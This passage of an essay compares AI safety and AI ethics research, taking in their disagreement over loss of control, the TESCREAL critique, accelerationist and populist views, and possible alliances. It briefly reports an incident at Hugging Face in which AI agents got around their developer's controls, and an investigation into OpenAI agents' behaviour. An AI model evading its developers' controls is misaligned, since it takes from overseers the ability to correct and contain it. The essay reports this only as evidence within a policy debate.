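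They also find real differences, chiefly over how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers tend to expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. This naturally leads them to disagree about urgency and funding, even if neither side has misunderstood the other. The break-in at Hugging Face should make sceptics take the risk somewhat more seriously, because agents got around their developer's controls, though it doesn't show that people would lose control permanently.

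The other difference is about values. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety research mostly tries to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two researchers who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether to spend a million pounds on a tiny reduction in extinction risk or on legal help for people wrongly accused of fraud.

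The practical case for cooperation doesn't depend on settling this. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the methods safety researchers use to study a model's internal workings could make bias audits more thorough. Karvonen and Marks did something similar when they found and neutralised a direction that carried information about race in hiring models. Their work is better evidence that tools from one field can be useful in the other than Casper's appeal to plausibility, although one success is little evidence of how often this will happen. Roytburg and Miller also propose tests that a model can pass only by both resisting manipulation and treating groups fairly. Such tests would reveal cases where improving one makes the other worse.

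### Critics who don't want to join

Some critics would refuse the invitation because they object to what the other side is trying to build. Gebru and Torres raise this objection in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI have roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that that movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among people trying to build AGI today. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders to "evade accountability". They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.

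Gebru connects this with the workers behind AI. She told TIME that many people like to picture a sentient machine that needs no human workers, and called this "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on." The Kenyan moderators described earlier are the kind of workers this picture would hide.

In reply, Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The movements in the bundle differ, and people can worry about losing control of AI without holding any of the other views. The argument from history also has a gap, because a machine could be misaligned even if the first people to worry about misalignment had terrible politics. Engineers would have to examine the machine to find out.

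The charge about evading accountability doesn't depend on that history, and it is easier to test. OpenAI answered California's lawsuit by pointing to its published reports and its concern about misalignment, which is how Gebru and Torres would expect a company to use safety work. But the investigation of its agents' behaviour also supplied facts that the state used against the company. Safety research can protect a company's reputation or provide evidence for a court, depending largely on who controls publication.

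Gebru and Torres are closer to some safety researchers on policy than their tone suggests. Häggström reports a growing feeling in the safety community that solving alignment is no longer enough and that developers may have to slow down. People could support stopping a company from trying to build AGI whether they think AGI is a dangerous fantasy or a real danger. They would still disagree about alignment research. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI may see work on making it obedient as helping the project, while a researcher who expects companies to build it anyway will consider that work essential.

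### Opponents and allies outside the two fields

Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster with fewer restrictions, now make the distraction charge too. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Progress since then has made "proven wrong" look premature. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead on AI, accused an Anthropic co-founder of using fear to win regulations that would favour the company.

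Ethics researchers have made similar complaints about companies that profit from talk of powerful AI, but they usually want more regulation, while the White House officials want less. This is Häggström's best argument for an alliance. If the public stops believing in catastrophic risk, its attention could shift to people who see both subjects as obstacles, rather than to biased hiring or data workers.

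Other groups don't fit either field. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described the rise of "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres, although a few people have turned to violence. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren have been on the same side of an AI bill.

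People can form alliances without agreeing about what machines want. A resident who opposes a data centre because of its turbines and a safety researcher who wants to slow down training may both be pleased if the council refuses permission. But the company may then build in another town, which would solve only the resident's problem.
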